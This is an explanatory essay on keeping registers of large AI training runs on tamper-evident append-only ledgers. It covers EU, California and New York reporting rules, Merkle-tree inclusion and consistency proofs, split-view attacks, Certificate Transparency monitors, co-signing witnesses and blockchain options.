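# Append-only ledgers for registering large AI training runs: what they prove and what still has to be measured

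## What a register of training runs would hold

A register of AI training runs is an official list of the computations that produce large AI models. It records who carried out each one, where, on which chips, and how much computation it took. Laws in the European Union, California and New York already require developers to report some of these facts, and researchers have proposed registers that would collect many more. A regulator could keep the register in an ordinary database or on an append-only ledger, the kind of record that underlies blockchains. People can add entries to such a ledger, but nobody can remove or alter one without leaving evidence. How useful the ledger would be depends on what information the entries contain and who supplies it.

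### Training runs and training compute

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets or updates those weights, from a recorded start to a recorded end. The first run, and traditionally the largest, is pre-training. The model begins with random weights. Software feeds it a batch of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions, and repeats this with the next batch. Later runs start from the weights produced by an earlier run. In fine-tuning, the developer repeats the procedure on a smaller, chosen dataset. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's own attempts at a task and shifts the weights towards whatever earned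 a high score. Training the most capable systems takes months and occupies a large share of a company's computing power, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, not the speed at which they are done. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 operations and its GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as many.

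Regulators would rather sort models by capability, but people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release, and compute is available sooner. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives four reasons for relying on compute. Capability has tended to rise with training compute, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Developers can estimate the amount of compute before training and know it before release. Outsiders such as cloud providers could potentially check it without seeing trade secrets. Because compute costs money, a threshold applies to the richest developers and spares the rest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that training compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one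 number, which providers can estimate fairly easily.

Training compute is an increasingly rough proxy for capability, and the European Commission calls it imperfect. Erben and colleagues list several developments that have weakened the link: models that do more of their computation while answering, training data generated by other models, self-play, and frequent small updates that make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Erben and colleagues advise using a threshold only to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models for closer scrutiny. The compute figures in a register can serve that purpose without measuring danger, as long as they are accurate.

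The definition doesn't fully settle which computation to include in the figure. Erben and colleagues recommend counting, by default, all computation that contributes directly to the weights of a released model, with specific exclusions. They offer rules for known techniques such as distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), but still expect the EU's phrase "cumulative" compute to need clarification. Two honest developers could therefore calculate different totals for the same work, so a gap between two figures doesn't by itself prove that anyone lied.

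### Who must report what today

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to notify the US federal government of frontier training runs, large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs. Under the order, 10^26 operations became a common threshold for extra scrutiny. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Later laws mostly concern models and the companies behind them rather than training runs themselves.

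The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations in total. *Article 51*, on the European Commission's website, also requires the Commission to amend that number when advances in algorithms or hardware make it necessary. Under *Article 52*, on the same website, the provider (roughly, the company that puts the model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The notification must include "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met."

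That wording doesn't include a number, but the Commission's guidelines require the provider to state the estimated compute and the method behind the estimate, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Providers also have a separate duty to keep technical documentation, which must include the computational resources used for training (for example the number of operations) and the training time, according to the requirements reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Providers keep this documentation themselves and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's body for these rules, on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

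The EU requires a compute figure, and only the Commission can enforce that duty. Since August 2026 it has been able to do so with fines. The Commission may also designate a model that nobody notified if it "becomes aware" of one, though Article 52 does not specify how it would. It must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk. That list is the closest thing the EU has to a public register, and it depends initially on what providers report about themselves.

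California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications of an earlier model. Developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report with each new one, including its release date, languages and intended uses. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models in-house. The law does not require a compute figure in any of these documents, and it does not require developers to register.

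The Office of Emergency Services reviews reports of safety incidents, but the reporting provisions assign nobody to check whether a given model crossed 10^26 operations. The drafters seem to have seen the difficulty, since California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase to describe the law's approach, in which companies disclose what they know about risks and government bodies have the power to verify those claims. Verifying a claim about risk is a different task from verifying the count of operations that brought the company under the law.

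New York comes closest to having an ordinary register, but it covers companies rather than training runs. The governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's 10^26 definition almost word for word. From 1 January 2027, a developer with revenue above $500 million may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that a new state office called DIGIT opened the portal for these statements on 10 November 2026.

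The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists what a statement must contain: the names under which the company does business, its addresses, its main owners and three contact people. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if something material changes. The statement has no field for a model, a run or a compute figure, although DIGIT may require further information. DIGIT receives the statements and publishes the names of the companies that filed. The attorney general enforces the act in court and announced a unit for that purpose on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

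Under both state laws, training compute determines whether a company is covered, but the company calculates the figure itself and doesn't have to show the calculation to anyone.

### Proposals for fuller registers

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national database in which developers would register each qualifying model before public release and confirm or update the entry twice a year. An entry would give the number of weights, the compute used in training, retraining and post-training, the amount, type and origin of the data, a high-level description of the architecture, general information about the hardware, the security measures, and the results of any evaluations. The proposal is deliberately modest. It includes no licensing or mandatory safety standards, and developers already have most of the required information. The government would fine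 companies that did not register, and businesses that use frontier models would have to check that the models are registered. McKernon and colleagues compare this with existing registers of chemicals and nuclear materials, where the authorities hold far more detail than they do about AI.

That design still registers models rather than training runs, and developers don't have to register a model until they release it. The register may therefore omit runs that fail and runs whose models developers keep for internal use.

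An essay in the magazine Asterisk, by an employee of the AI company Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, proposes registering training runs before they begin. Anyone with a large number of advanced chips would "preregister" each run, stating what they meant to train and how, which safety measures were in place and which evaluations they planned. The body receiving these filings would also keep a registry of the chips and their owners, built on the identifying numbers that manufacturers already put on them. Either the AI company or the data centre could file the preregistration, or both could, as an extra check. Filing by both would be the most useful for a register, because an inspector could ask about any mismatch between the two reports. It would be less useful where the developer owns the data centre, because both reports would then come from the same company.

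Erben and colleagues suggest that developers give notification under the EU Act at a similar moment, when they commit resources to pre-training. Belfield goes further and proposes that advance notice of a run grow into a risk assessment, comparable to the safety case a nuclear plant operator must submit, and perhaps in time into formal approval. Operators of the largest data centres would supply usage reports. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise and monitor the national systems, and only countries with a certified system could import the most advanced chips. A register under such an agency would have readers in several countries, some of them rivals, and not all of them would trust the office that kept it.

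### The fields of an entry

None of these rules and proposals lays down a complete entry for a training run. Together they supply most of the pieces.

| Field | What the entry would state | Where something like it already appears |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, owners, contact person | Disclosure statement under the New York State Senate text |
| Chips | Type and number of processors, perhaps their identifying numbers | Hardware description in McKernon and colleagues; chip registry in Asterisk |
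| Site | The data centre or centres | Data-centre reporting in Belfield |
| Start and end | Dates on which the run began and finished | Training time in the EU's technical documentation |
| Training compute | Number of operations, with the method of estimation | EU notification |
| Data | Amount, type and origin | EU technical documentation; McKernon and colleagues |
| Parent model | The earlier model, if any, whose weights the run started from | Counting of later modifications in California and New York |

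Each entry would need to name the parent model, because cumulative thresholds depend on it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^24 operations and some months later trains it further with 4 × 10^24. The model's total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the EU threshold, although neither run reaches it alone. Readers of the register would notice this only if they could trace the second entry back to the first.

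Several fields would also start out as forecasts. A developer who registers before a run can give only the planned dates and an estimate of the compute, and has to supply the real values afterwards. Runs stop early, move to another site, or continue for longer than planned. Amendments would therefore be routine, and a regulator would need a way to tell disclosed corrections from undisclosed ones. Some of the contents are also commercially sensitive. McKernon and colleagues want the registry to be "pragmatically confidential", and the Commission must respect trade secrets when it publishes its own list. Parts of an entry would probably be visible only to the regulator.

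### An entry with the wrong number

A hypothetical register for the EU market has these fields and covers every run above 10^23 operations, the level at which the European Commission starts to regard a model that generates language as general-purpose. A developer trains a new model from scratch with 1.6 × 10^25 operations but enters 8 × 10^24 in the compute field. All the other fields are correct.

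The entered figure is half the true one and puts the model just below the EU threshold. Under the true figure, the developer would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under the entered figure, it has only the ordinary duties of a general-purpose provider and can keep its compute records to itself until the AI Office asks for them. If it releases the model under a qualifying open-source licence, it may not have to give the AI Office any technical documentation. California and New York would not treat the model as a frontier model under either figure, since both are far below 10^26.

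A year after the developer filed this entry, it still shows the figure the developer submitted, 8 × 10^24. That figure was false when it was filed, but it is ordinary for a large model and nothing about it looks wrong. The developer may also have carried out another run in the same months and never registered it, and a reader could not discover that from this entry.

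## How an append-only ledger exposes later changes

Suppose the developer had entered the true figure, 1.6 × 10^25 operations, but wanted to lower it a year later. In an ordinary database, anyone with an administrator's password could overwrite that figure with 8 × 10^24, and the page would show no sign of the change. An append-only ledger doesn't prevent the overwriting, but it links the entries so that anyone who kept a few bytes from before the change can detect it.

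### Hashes and chains

The basic tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash is 32 bytes long. Anyone can compute a file's hash quickly, the same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit of the file gives a completely different one. Two different files with the same hash are called a collision. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, but with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find one, and this is the most important property for a ledger.

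A regulator who recorded the hash of each entry on arrival could check any entry later by hashing it again, but outsiders would still have to trust the regulator's records. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, wanted to remove the need for that kind of trust. Their model was the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry afterwards. They first considered a service that would keep a dated copy of every document, but nothing would prevent it from colluding with a customer over the date. So they had the service link its certificates by including in each one the hash of the customer's document, the time, and details of the previous certificate, including a hash that depends on all the earlier ones.

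In a simplified form, the link for entry n in a register would be

link(n) = H(entry(n), link(n − 1)),

where H is the hash function. If someone alters entry 3, link 3 changes, and so does every link after it. To hide the alteration, the forger would have to replace every later link, including those already in other people's hands.

Haber and Stornetta's scheme relied on other customers to check certificates. Anyone who doubted a certificate could ask the next customer for theirs, compare the two, and continue down the chain. The remaining attack Haber and Stornetta saw was a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. Just later described a collusion attack on the scheme in *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*. The scheme therefore needed honest holders of the links as well as strong hashes.

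Chains are also slow to check. Someone who trusts only the latest link and wants to verify entry 3 has to check every entry filed after it.

### A tree of eight entries

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, reduced the work by arranging the hashes in a tree, as the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had done for a directory of encryption keys. A Merkle tree for eight entries starts with the hash of each entry, h1 to h8. The operator hashes these in pairs, so that h12 = H(h1, h2), and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one value remains, the root R8.

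```
                    R8
             /              \
        h1234                h5678
        /    \               /    \
     h12      h34         h56      h78
     / \      / \         / \      / \
   h1   h2  h3   h4     h5   h6  h7   h8
```

*RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives the exact rules for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Under these rules, a log adds one marker byte before hashing an entry and a different one before hashing a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off an inner value of the tree as an entry. The log's operator signs each new root by attaching a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check.

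Let the developer's entry be number 3. To prove that it is in the ledger, the operator gives a reader the entry and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The reader hashes the entry to get h3 and then computes

- h34 = H(h3, h4)
- h1234 = H(h12, h34)
- R8 = H(h1234, h5678).

If the last result equals the root the operator published, entry 3 is in the ledger exactly as shown. This is an inclusion proof, and the reader can check it without the other seven entries.

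An inclusion proof applies to a single version of the ledger. An operator could sign one root today and another tomorrow over a different history, and each would have valid inclusion proofs. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, solved this problem with a short proof, now usually called a consistency proof, that the later version of the ledger contains the earlier version's history unchanged.

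Suppose the ledger had six entries yesterday, with root R6 = H(h1234, h56), and has eight today, with root R8. A reader who kept R6 asks for a consistency proof, and the operator sends h1234, h56 and h78. Hashing h1234 with h56 must give R6. Hashing h56 with h78, and then h1234 with the result, must give R8. Both calculations use the same h1234 and h56, and nobody could feasibly find a different pair that gives R6, so if both checks pass, the first six entries are unchanged under R8. If the reader had last looked when the ledger had four entries, the operator would only need to send h5678, because the old root would be h1234.

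Now the developer persuades the operator to change the figure in entry 3 to 8 × 10^24. The altered entry has a new hash, so h34 changes, then h1234, then the root. Unless the operator can find a hash collision, either the inclusion proof or the consistency proof will fail. If the operator leaves R8 in place, the altered entry has no valid inclusion proof, because hashing it with h4, h12 and h5678 no longer gives R8. If the operator publishes a new root instead, the inclusion proof works but the consistency proof fails, because no single value of h1234 fits both R6, which was computed from the old value, and the new root.

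A failed consistency proof doesn't show which entry changed, so somebody needs a copy of the original to find out. A rival company or an official who had saved the old entry 3, its three hashes and the signed root could show what the figure used to be.

The developer can also correct the figure openly by filing a ninth entry that amends the third. The new root is then H(R8, h9), and the consistency proof is the single hash h9. Readers can see both figures, which distinguishes this correction from an undisclosed one.

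### How the proofs scale

Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the inclusion proof. Eight entries need three hashes, and a million need about 20, or 640 bytes. Zhang (2026) built a ledger of this kind to record the actions of AI agents on personal computers. *Right to History*, the paper describing it, reports 448-byte proofs at 10,000 entries, or fourteen 32-byte hashes. Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million events, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. Consistency proofs are about as short. By the formula in RFC 9162, a million entries need at most 21 hashes.

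A register of large training runs would probably be far smaller than that. Any reader allowed to see all of it could download every entry and recompute the root. Short proofs would be more useful where entries are confidential, since a customer or a foreign official could check one entry and receive the others only as hashes. (A plain hash doesn't hide a number that a reader can guess and test, so confidential fields would need a commitment, which adds random data before hashing.)

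Regulators would often ask to see every entry by a given developer. The tree stores entries in order of arrival, so it has no short proof that the operator left none out. *SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a survey of transparency systems built on logs, explains that sorting the tree by name makes lookups efficient but makes it inefficient to prove that the log has only grown. *Certificate Transparency with Enhancements and Short Proofs* (Singh, Sengupta and Ruj, 2017) uses one tree in order of time and another for searching. For a register of a few thousand entries, it would be simpler to read them all.

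### Why someone outside must keep an old root

A ledger like this is tamper-evident, which is weaker than tamper-proof. An operator who controls the machine can still overwrite entry 3 or wipe the disk. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to prevent that and rely on copies kept elsewhere to preserve the data. A lost entry can't be recovered from the root, because nobody can reconstruct a full record from a hash. Terms vary, and Hicks uses "tamper resistance" to mean that changing any part of the tree changes its root.

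Detecting a change depends on someone being able to compare the old roots with the new ones. If the operator has the only copies of R6 and R8, it can change entry 3, rebuild the tree, sign new roots with the old dates and delete the originals. Every proof will then work. Zhang's system doesn't defend against this attack, because someone with full control of the computer can stop the program, edit the stored records and reconstruct the tree. Zhang's proposed defence includes recording the roots somewhere else. In *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, Haber and Stornetta likewise make security depend on both the hash function and the "reliable availability of certain hash values".

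The outsider needs to store only the latest root, the number of entries under it and the operator's signature. After checking that a new root extends the old one, they can discard the old one. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing a root in newspaper advertisements every day, so that libraries would preserve it on microfilm. Crosby and Wallach require everyone who adds an entry to pass the resulting signed root to auditors immediately, and they assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. They write that the log is by definition not tamper-evident if the operator knows that nobody will audit an entry.

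For a register of training runs, someone other than the developer also needs to keep the roots. In many logs, the person who filed a record is most likely to complain when it changes, but here the developer would want the change. Crosby and Wallach designed their log to expose tampering even when a record's original author helps the operator. A regulator in another country or a competing developer would have more reason to keep the roots.

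The operator also has to release roots promptly. If it releases a root only once a day, an entry filed in the morning can be changed before the next root without leaving a trace outside the ledger. A reader also cannot tell from one root whether the operator gave everyone else the same one. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem outside their specification.

### What a date on the ledger proves

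If a newspaper printed a root on 1 March, every entry under that root existed by 1 March. Haber and Stornetta point out that any amount of time can pass between writing a document and stamping it, so a timestamp is generally evidence only that nobody back-dated the document. Bayer and colleagues add that to show a document is no older than a certain moment, its author has to include something that nobody could have predicted before then. The author could use the previous day's root, for example.

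Neither method shows when the training run took place. If entry 3 gives the run's dates as 1 October to 15 January, the printed root proves only that someone had filed those dates by 1 March. The run could have started in August, still been going on in March, or never happened.

Haber and Stornetta describe an exception, in which the timestamping is part of the event. If a telephone switch needed linking information from the previous call before it could process the next one, the links would show that each call happened after the one before it and before the one after it. A form that someone fills in about a training run has no such link to the chips that did the training.

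Dating in one direction would still help with advance registration, such as the filing before each run the Asterisk essay proposes. A developer who failed to file in September couldn't insert a September filing in December, because no root that outsiders had kept from September would cover it. The links alone place an entry only between its neighbours, so Haber and Stornetta recommend their scheme for settings with many documents. A register might receive only a few filings a week, so its operator would do better to publish roots on a fixed schedule.

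Timestamps are most valuable when the motive to alter a record arises after it is stamped. Haber and Stornetta call such documents "tamper-unpredictable" and give the example of a company that routinely stamps all its papers before anyone knows which will turn out to be incriminating. Compute figures partly fit this description. If the European Commission changes its threshold, or an accident draws attention to a model, a developer may wish an old figure were smaller, but by then outsiders will have had the root for months. However, a developer who already knows the threshold has the motive on the day of filing and can enter a smaller figure then.

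### If the cryptography fails

All of this assumes that nobody can find collisions in the hash function or forge signatures, and that nobody has stolen a signing key. A register might have to last for decades, and cryptographic methods don't always stay secure that long.

This became a pressing concern in December 2026. On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that each company, during tests of models it had not released, had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which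 are meant to withstand quantum computers.

*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that neither the two companies nor the National Security Agency named any algorithms. A ledger operator therefore can't tell from the public statements whether the findings affect its signature scheme, its hash function or neither, and would have to prepare for either to fail.

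If the signature scheme were broken, a reader with a trustworthy copy of R6 could still catch the change to entry 3, because inclusion and consistency proofs consist only of hashes. Haber and Stornetta likewise note that their links constrain dates even without signatures. But signatures would no longer prove who filed an entry or issued a root. A forger could file new entries in a developer's name or issue roots in the operator's, and the operator could dismiss an embarrassing old root as a forgery. The operator would find it much harder to disown a root printed in a newspaper.

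Signatures made before the signature scheme failed can remain good evidence. Bayer and colleagues reason that if a signed document was timestamped while the scheme was still sound, the signature dates from a time when only the key's owner could have made it. If the operator hashes each entry together with the developer's signature, a single root that outsiders hold from before the failure protects every developer signature up to that point. The operator can sign the current root with a new scheme and continue the ledger. The same reasoning applies to a stolen key if the timestamp predates the theft.

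It is hard to know when the failure began. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses have always existed, and they are withholding the exact timelines of their discoveries. Someone else could have found one earlier and told nobody. To be safe, a stamp has to predate the moment anyone could first exploit the weakness, which may be long before the first announcement. This is a reason to change schemes early. The two companies have moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

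A broken hash function would do more damage. Haber and Stornetta point out that it would call all earlier timestamps into question, whereas in a system for bank transfers, payments made before a break remain valid. The damage would depend on the attack. If attackers could produce collisions but could not match the hash of an existing file, entries that honest developers had already filed would be safe. A dishonest developer would have had to construct two entries with the same hash before filing, one with 1.6 × 10^25 and the other with 8 × 10^24, then file one and swap it for the other later. Both versions would also have to make sense to a reader. Haber and Stornetta suggest that a strict document format makes such pairs harder to find, which favours short entries with fixed fields over long attachments.

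The remedy is to re-stamp the old entries with a new hash function before the old one fails. Haber and Stornetta first proposed stamping only the old certificate, a mistake they corrected with Bayer a year later. The certificate contains only the document's old hash, which a different document might match once collisions are possible. The new stamp has to cover the document and its certificate together.

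To re-stamp the register, the operator would hash the full text of each entry together with its old inclusion proof and signed root, using the new function, then build a new tree and give the new root to outsiders. Years later, the new root would show that the entry with 1.6 × 10^25 and its old proof both existed on the day of re-stamping. Nobody could have forged the old proof at that time, so the original date would still be reliable.

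Re-stamping requires the full text of the entries. Haber and Stornetta's service received only hashes, which they considered an advantage because it kept customers' documents private. A register that stored only hashes would depend on developers to produce the originals in time, and a developer with an inconvenient entry could deliberately miss the deadline. The regulator would be safer keeping the full entries itself, even if it published only their hashes.

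## Who keeps the ledger, and how readers know they see the same one

An operator can pass every check in the previous section by keeping two ledgers. Suppose a national office runs the register and wants to shield a domestic developer from a treaty partner, a foreign government with the right to read the register. The office writes two versions of the developer's entry 3, with the true compute figure of 1.6 × 10^25 operations in ledger A and a false figure of 8 × 10^24 in ledger B. The other seven entries are identical. The office always sends ledger A to the home regulator and ledger B to the treaty partner.

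Cryptographers call this a split view, and hash chaining doesn't expose it. Each ledger has its own valid hashes and root, and the office's signature on both roots is genuine. If the treaty partner asks for an inclusion proof for entry 3, the office computes one from ledger B, and it verifies. When a ninth entry arrives, the office adds it to both ledgers, and both readers get valid consistency proofs. A consistency proof links a reader's current root to the root that reader saw earlier, so it can't reveal what another reader saw.

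The two readers would discover the trick by comparing roots. Two different roots for a ledger of eight entries, both signed by the office, prove that the office cheated, and anyone can check that proof. A root is only 64 characters when written out, so the two governments could compare theirs by telephone. Users of a messaging service find this harder because, as *Fortress* (2026) describes, their messages to each other pass through the server they want to check. Governments have other channels, but they have to use them regularly, and a home regulator who was part of the scheme could read out the root of ledger B.

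Readers therefore need outside help. *Gyokuro* (2026), a paper on private database lookups, lists the candidates as monitors, users who exchange what they have seen, and blockchains.

### Certificate Transparency and its monitors

The largest working system of this kind protects websites. A secure site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to a particular domain name. Hundreds of certificate authorities can issue certificates, and a browser will normally accept one for any site from any of them. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for Google's domains and others. The owners of those sites had no list they could check for certificates they had never requested.

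Under Certificate Transparency, published as a specification in 2013, certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue to public append-only logs, and monitors read the logs on behalf of site owners. The system makes false certificates visible but doesn't stop an authority from issuing them. Monitoring exposed several that Symantec had issued, and Chrome later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

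A log operator answers each submission with a signed receipt, a promise to add the certificate within a set time, typically a day. Browsers accept a certificate that carries receipts from two different logs. They don't ask for an inclusion proof, partly because the request would reveal to the log's operator which site the user was visiting. A dishonest operator could therefore issue a receipt and never add the certificate, or add it only to a version of the log that monitors don't see.

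In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz and Künnemann (2026) examined whether the system's evidence would identify every party responsible for a false certificate and no innocent one. They modelled the system in Tamarin, software that searches for attacks on a protocol and can prove that none exists within the model.

The basic system meets that standard only if both the logs and the monitor are honest. A dishonest log can hide the false certificate from the monitor, and then nobody can blame the authority that issued it. Browsers trust a pool of seven or eight log operators and require receipts from two, so an attacker needs two dishonest operators, who can be any two in the pool.

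Chrome has a partial remedy. Users who opt in send a random sample of the certificates and receipts they encounter to a monitor run by Google, which checks that the logs kept their promises. With an honest monitor, Treitz and Künnemann proved, this check identifies dishonest logs as well as dishonest authorities. It covers only the certificates it samples, however. If the chance of auditing each one is p, the chance of catching at least one of n false certificates is

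1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each certificate has a 1% chance of being checked, the chance of catching at least one of a hundred false certificates is 63%, but the chance of catching a single false one is only 1%. A register of training runs might contain only one false or missing entry, so sampling would be a poor choice. With a few hundred entries a year, an auditor could check every receipt.

They also tested a proposal called gossip, in which users pass the roots they have seen to a monitor. The monitor can then prove that a log showed two versions, but it can't tell whether an authority did anything wrong, because a root doesn't reveal the certificates beneath it. Similarly, if the treaty partner held only roots, it could prove that the office kept two ledgers, but it couldn't show which entry differed or what the developer had signed. To hold the developer responsible, it would need the signed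 entry, which a confidential register might not give it.

The monitor can also fail by finding a false certificate and not reporting it. Treitz and Künnemann modelled a remedy in which monitors sign receipts too, but nobody has deployed it. They also worry about concentration of control, since Google in effect decides which logs all browsers trust, operates some of those logs, and runs the only monitor that receives Chrome's samples.

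Running a log takes work. Valsorda (2026), in *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th*, describes a log whose traffic rose from about 20 submissions a second to between 100 and 400. For half an hour it rejected most new submissions, though it lost none it had accepted. Few organisations have much reason to take on this work. Writing for the Chrome team, DeBlasio (2026) says in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like* that finding enough capacity has been difficult for years. A register with a few filings a week would avoid the traffic problem, but it would still need monitors who kept reading it when nothing seemed wrong.

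### Co-signing witnesses

Browser makers are now replacing this system with one in which outside organisations co-sign the logs. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a plan in which a certificate authority will keep its own log and sign one root for potentially millions of certificates. An authority won't be able to issue a certificate without logging it. This advantage doesn't carry over to training runs, which a developer can start without filing anything. Chrome's rules, as DeBlasio previews them, add a second signature from a separate organisation that keeps a full copy of the log. Apple will require three signatures, according to Ivezic's *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (2026). The new certificates should be available very early in 2027, and most other major browsers have announced support, according to Google's *Keeping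 HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026).

An outsider can prevent a split view without keeping a full copy of the ledger. A witness keeps only the latest root, checks that each new root extends it, and then adds its signature. Readers reject any root that lacks enough witness signatures. In the running example, a witness that had signed the root of ledger A would refuse to sign the root of ledger B, because no valid proof connects them.

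The number of witnesses who would have to cheat to support a split view depends on how many signatures readers require. If readers require signatures from k of n witnesses, the office needs k signatures on each of its two conflicting roots. Any two groups of k witnesses share at least 2k − n members, who must have signed both roots. An honest witness never does this, so a split view requires at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses. That minimum is three if readers require four signatures from five witnesses, but only one if they require two from three.

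Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* uses the two-of-three rule for a small public log of encryption keys. One of the three witnesses belongs to Valsorda's company, Geomys, which also runs the log. By the arithmetic above, Geomys could show two versions of the log without an outside accomplice by sending a different version to each of the other two witnesses and signing both itself. That may be acceptable in a demonstration, but a register of training runs would need witnesses independent of its operator.

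Valsorda also discusses a rule of three signatures out of ten. Here 2k − n is negative, so an operator could assemble two separate groups of honest witnesses. To remedy this, monitors must collect signatures from at least eight of the ten, because any three that another reader sees will then include at least one of those eight.

Requiring more signatures makes the ledger easier to stop. If readers require signatures from four of five witnesses, any two witnesses can freeze the ledger by refusing to sign, though they can't rewrite it. The operator can also hide new entries from a reader by repeatedly sending an old root. Witness signatures are timestamped, so a careful reader can reject a root that is too old.

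Adding witnesses to the keyserver took about 40 lines of code and delays each new root by less than a second. Finding independent witnesses is harder. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports 15 small witness devices held by trusted custodians, but a single team at Google, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them, so they give less protection than witnesses run by 15 unrelated organisations would.

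Witnesses also don't read the entries, so even a rival developer could serve as a witness for a confidential register without learning anything from the hashes. For the same reason, a witness's signature on a root wouldn't show that the compute figures it covers are true.

### Permissioned and public blockchains

A witnessed ledger still depends on one operator, who can refuse a filing or lose the data. A permissioned blockchain divides the operator's job among named members. Each runs a server, called a node, with its own copy of the ledger. One member proposes a batch of entries, called a block, that includes the hash of the previous block. The others check the new block against agreed rules, and it joins the ledger once enough of them have signed it. This procedure is called consensus.

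By the same overlap arithmetic, if five members run the ledger and each block needs four signatures, three members would have to cheat to create a split view, and two could halt the ledger. This assumes a consensus method that tolerates dishonest members, since some tolerate only crashed machines. If one member ignores a government's filing, the government can submit it through another. But the five institutions must run and secure servers for as long as the register lasts, agree on every software change and decide who may join. Each also holds a full copy of the ledger, so confidential fields have to be encrypted or kept elsewhere.

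A public blockchain has no list of members, and one person could run a thousand nodes, so the network ties influence to a scarce resource rather than to the number of nodes. Bitcoin uses computing work, and Ethereum uses money that participants deposit and can lose. To rewrite an old record, an attacker would need most of the computing power or a very large share of the deposits.

A register would keep its entries itself and pay a fee to post only its roots to the blockchain, which would then act as a witness. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* makes the case for this with a log of software signatures. An attacker who controls a reader's internet connection can block the honest witnesses, and a government can order several witnesses to cooperate. A network that anyone can join is much harder to coerce. But a reader who can't reach the honest witnesses may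 not be able to reach the blockchain either. The office could also post every root on time while refusing to show anyone the underlying entries.

| Arrangement | Who must cooperate in a split view | Who could withhold entries | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, outside monitors | The operator alone, until readers compare roots | The operator | Monitors' time |
| One operator, five witnesses, four signatures required | The operator and three witnesses | The operator; two witnesses could block new roots | Finding independent witnesses |
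| Permissioned blockchain, five members, four signatures required | Three members | Two members could block new entries | Five secure nodes and joint management |
| Public blockchain holding the roots | Whoever controls enough computing power or deposits | The office that holds the entries | Fees and reliance on an outside network |

### Rival states and a single regulator

The best argument for a blockchain is that states may be unable to agree on an operator. "No one trusts each other in nuclear diplomacy," says Cindy Vestergaard, a safeguards researcher, in an article from the Stanley Center. The same could be true of an international register of training runs. Belfield's proposed International AI Agency could run the register, but a member state might fear that the agency would delay an embarrassing correction under pressure from a more powerful member. A state with its own blockchain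 node could propose the correction itself and would keep a copy of everything already on the ledger.

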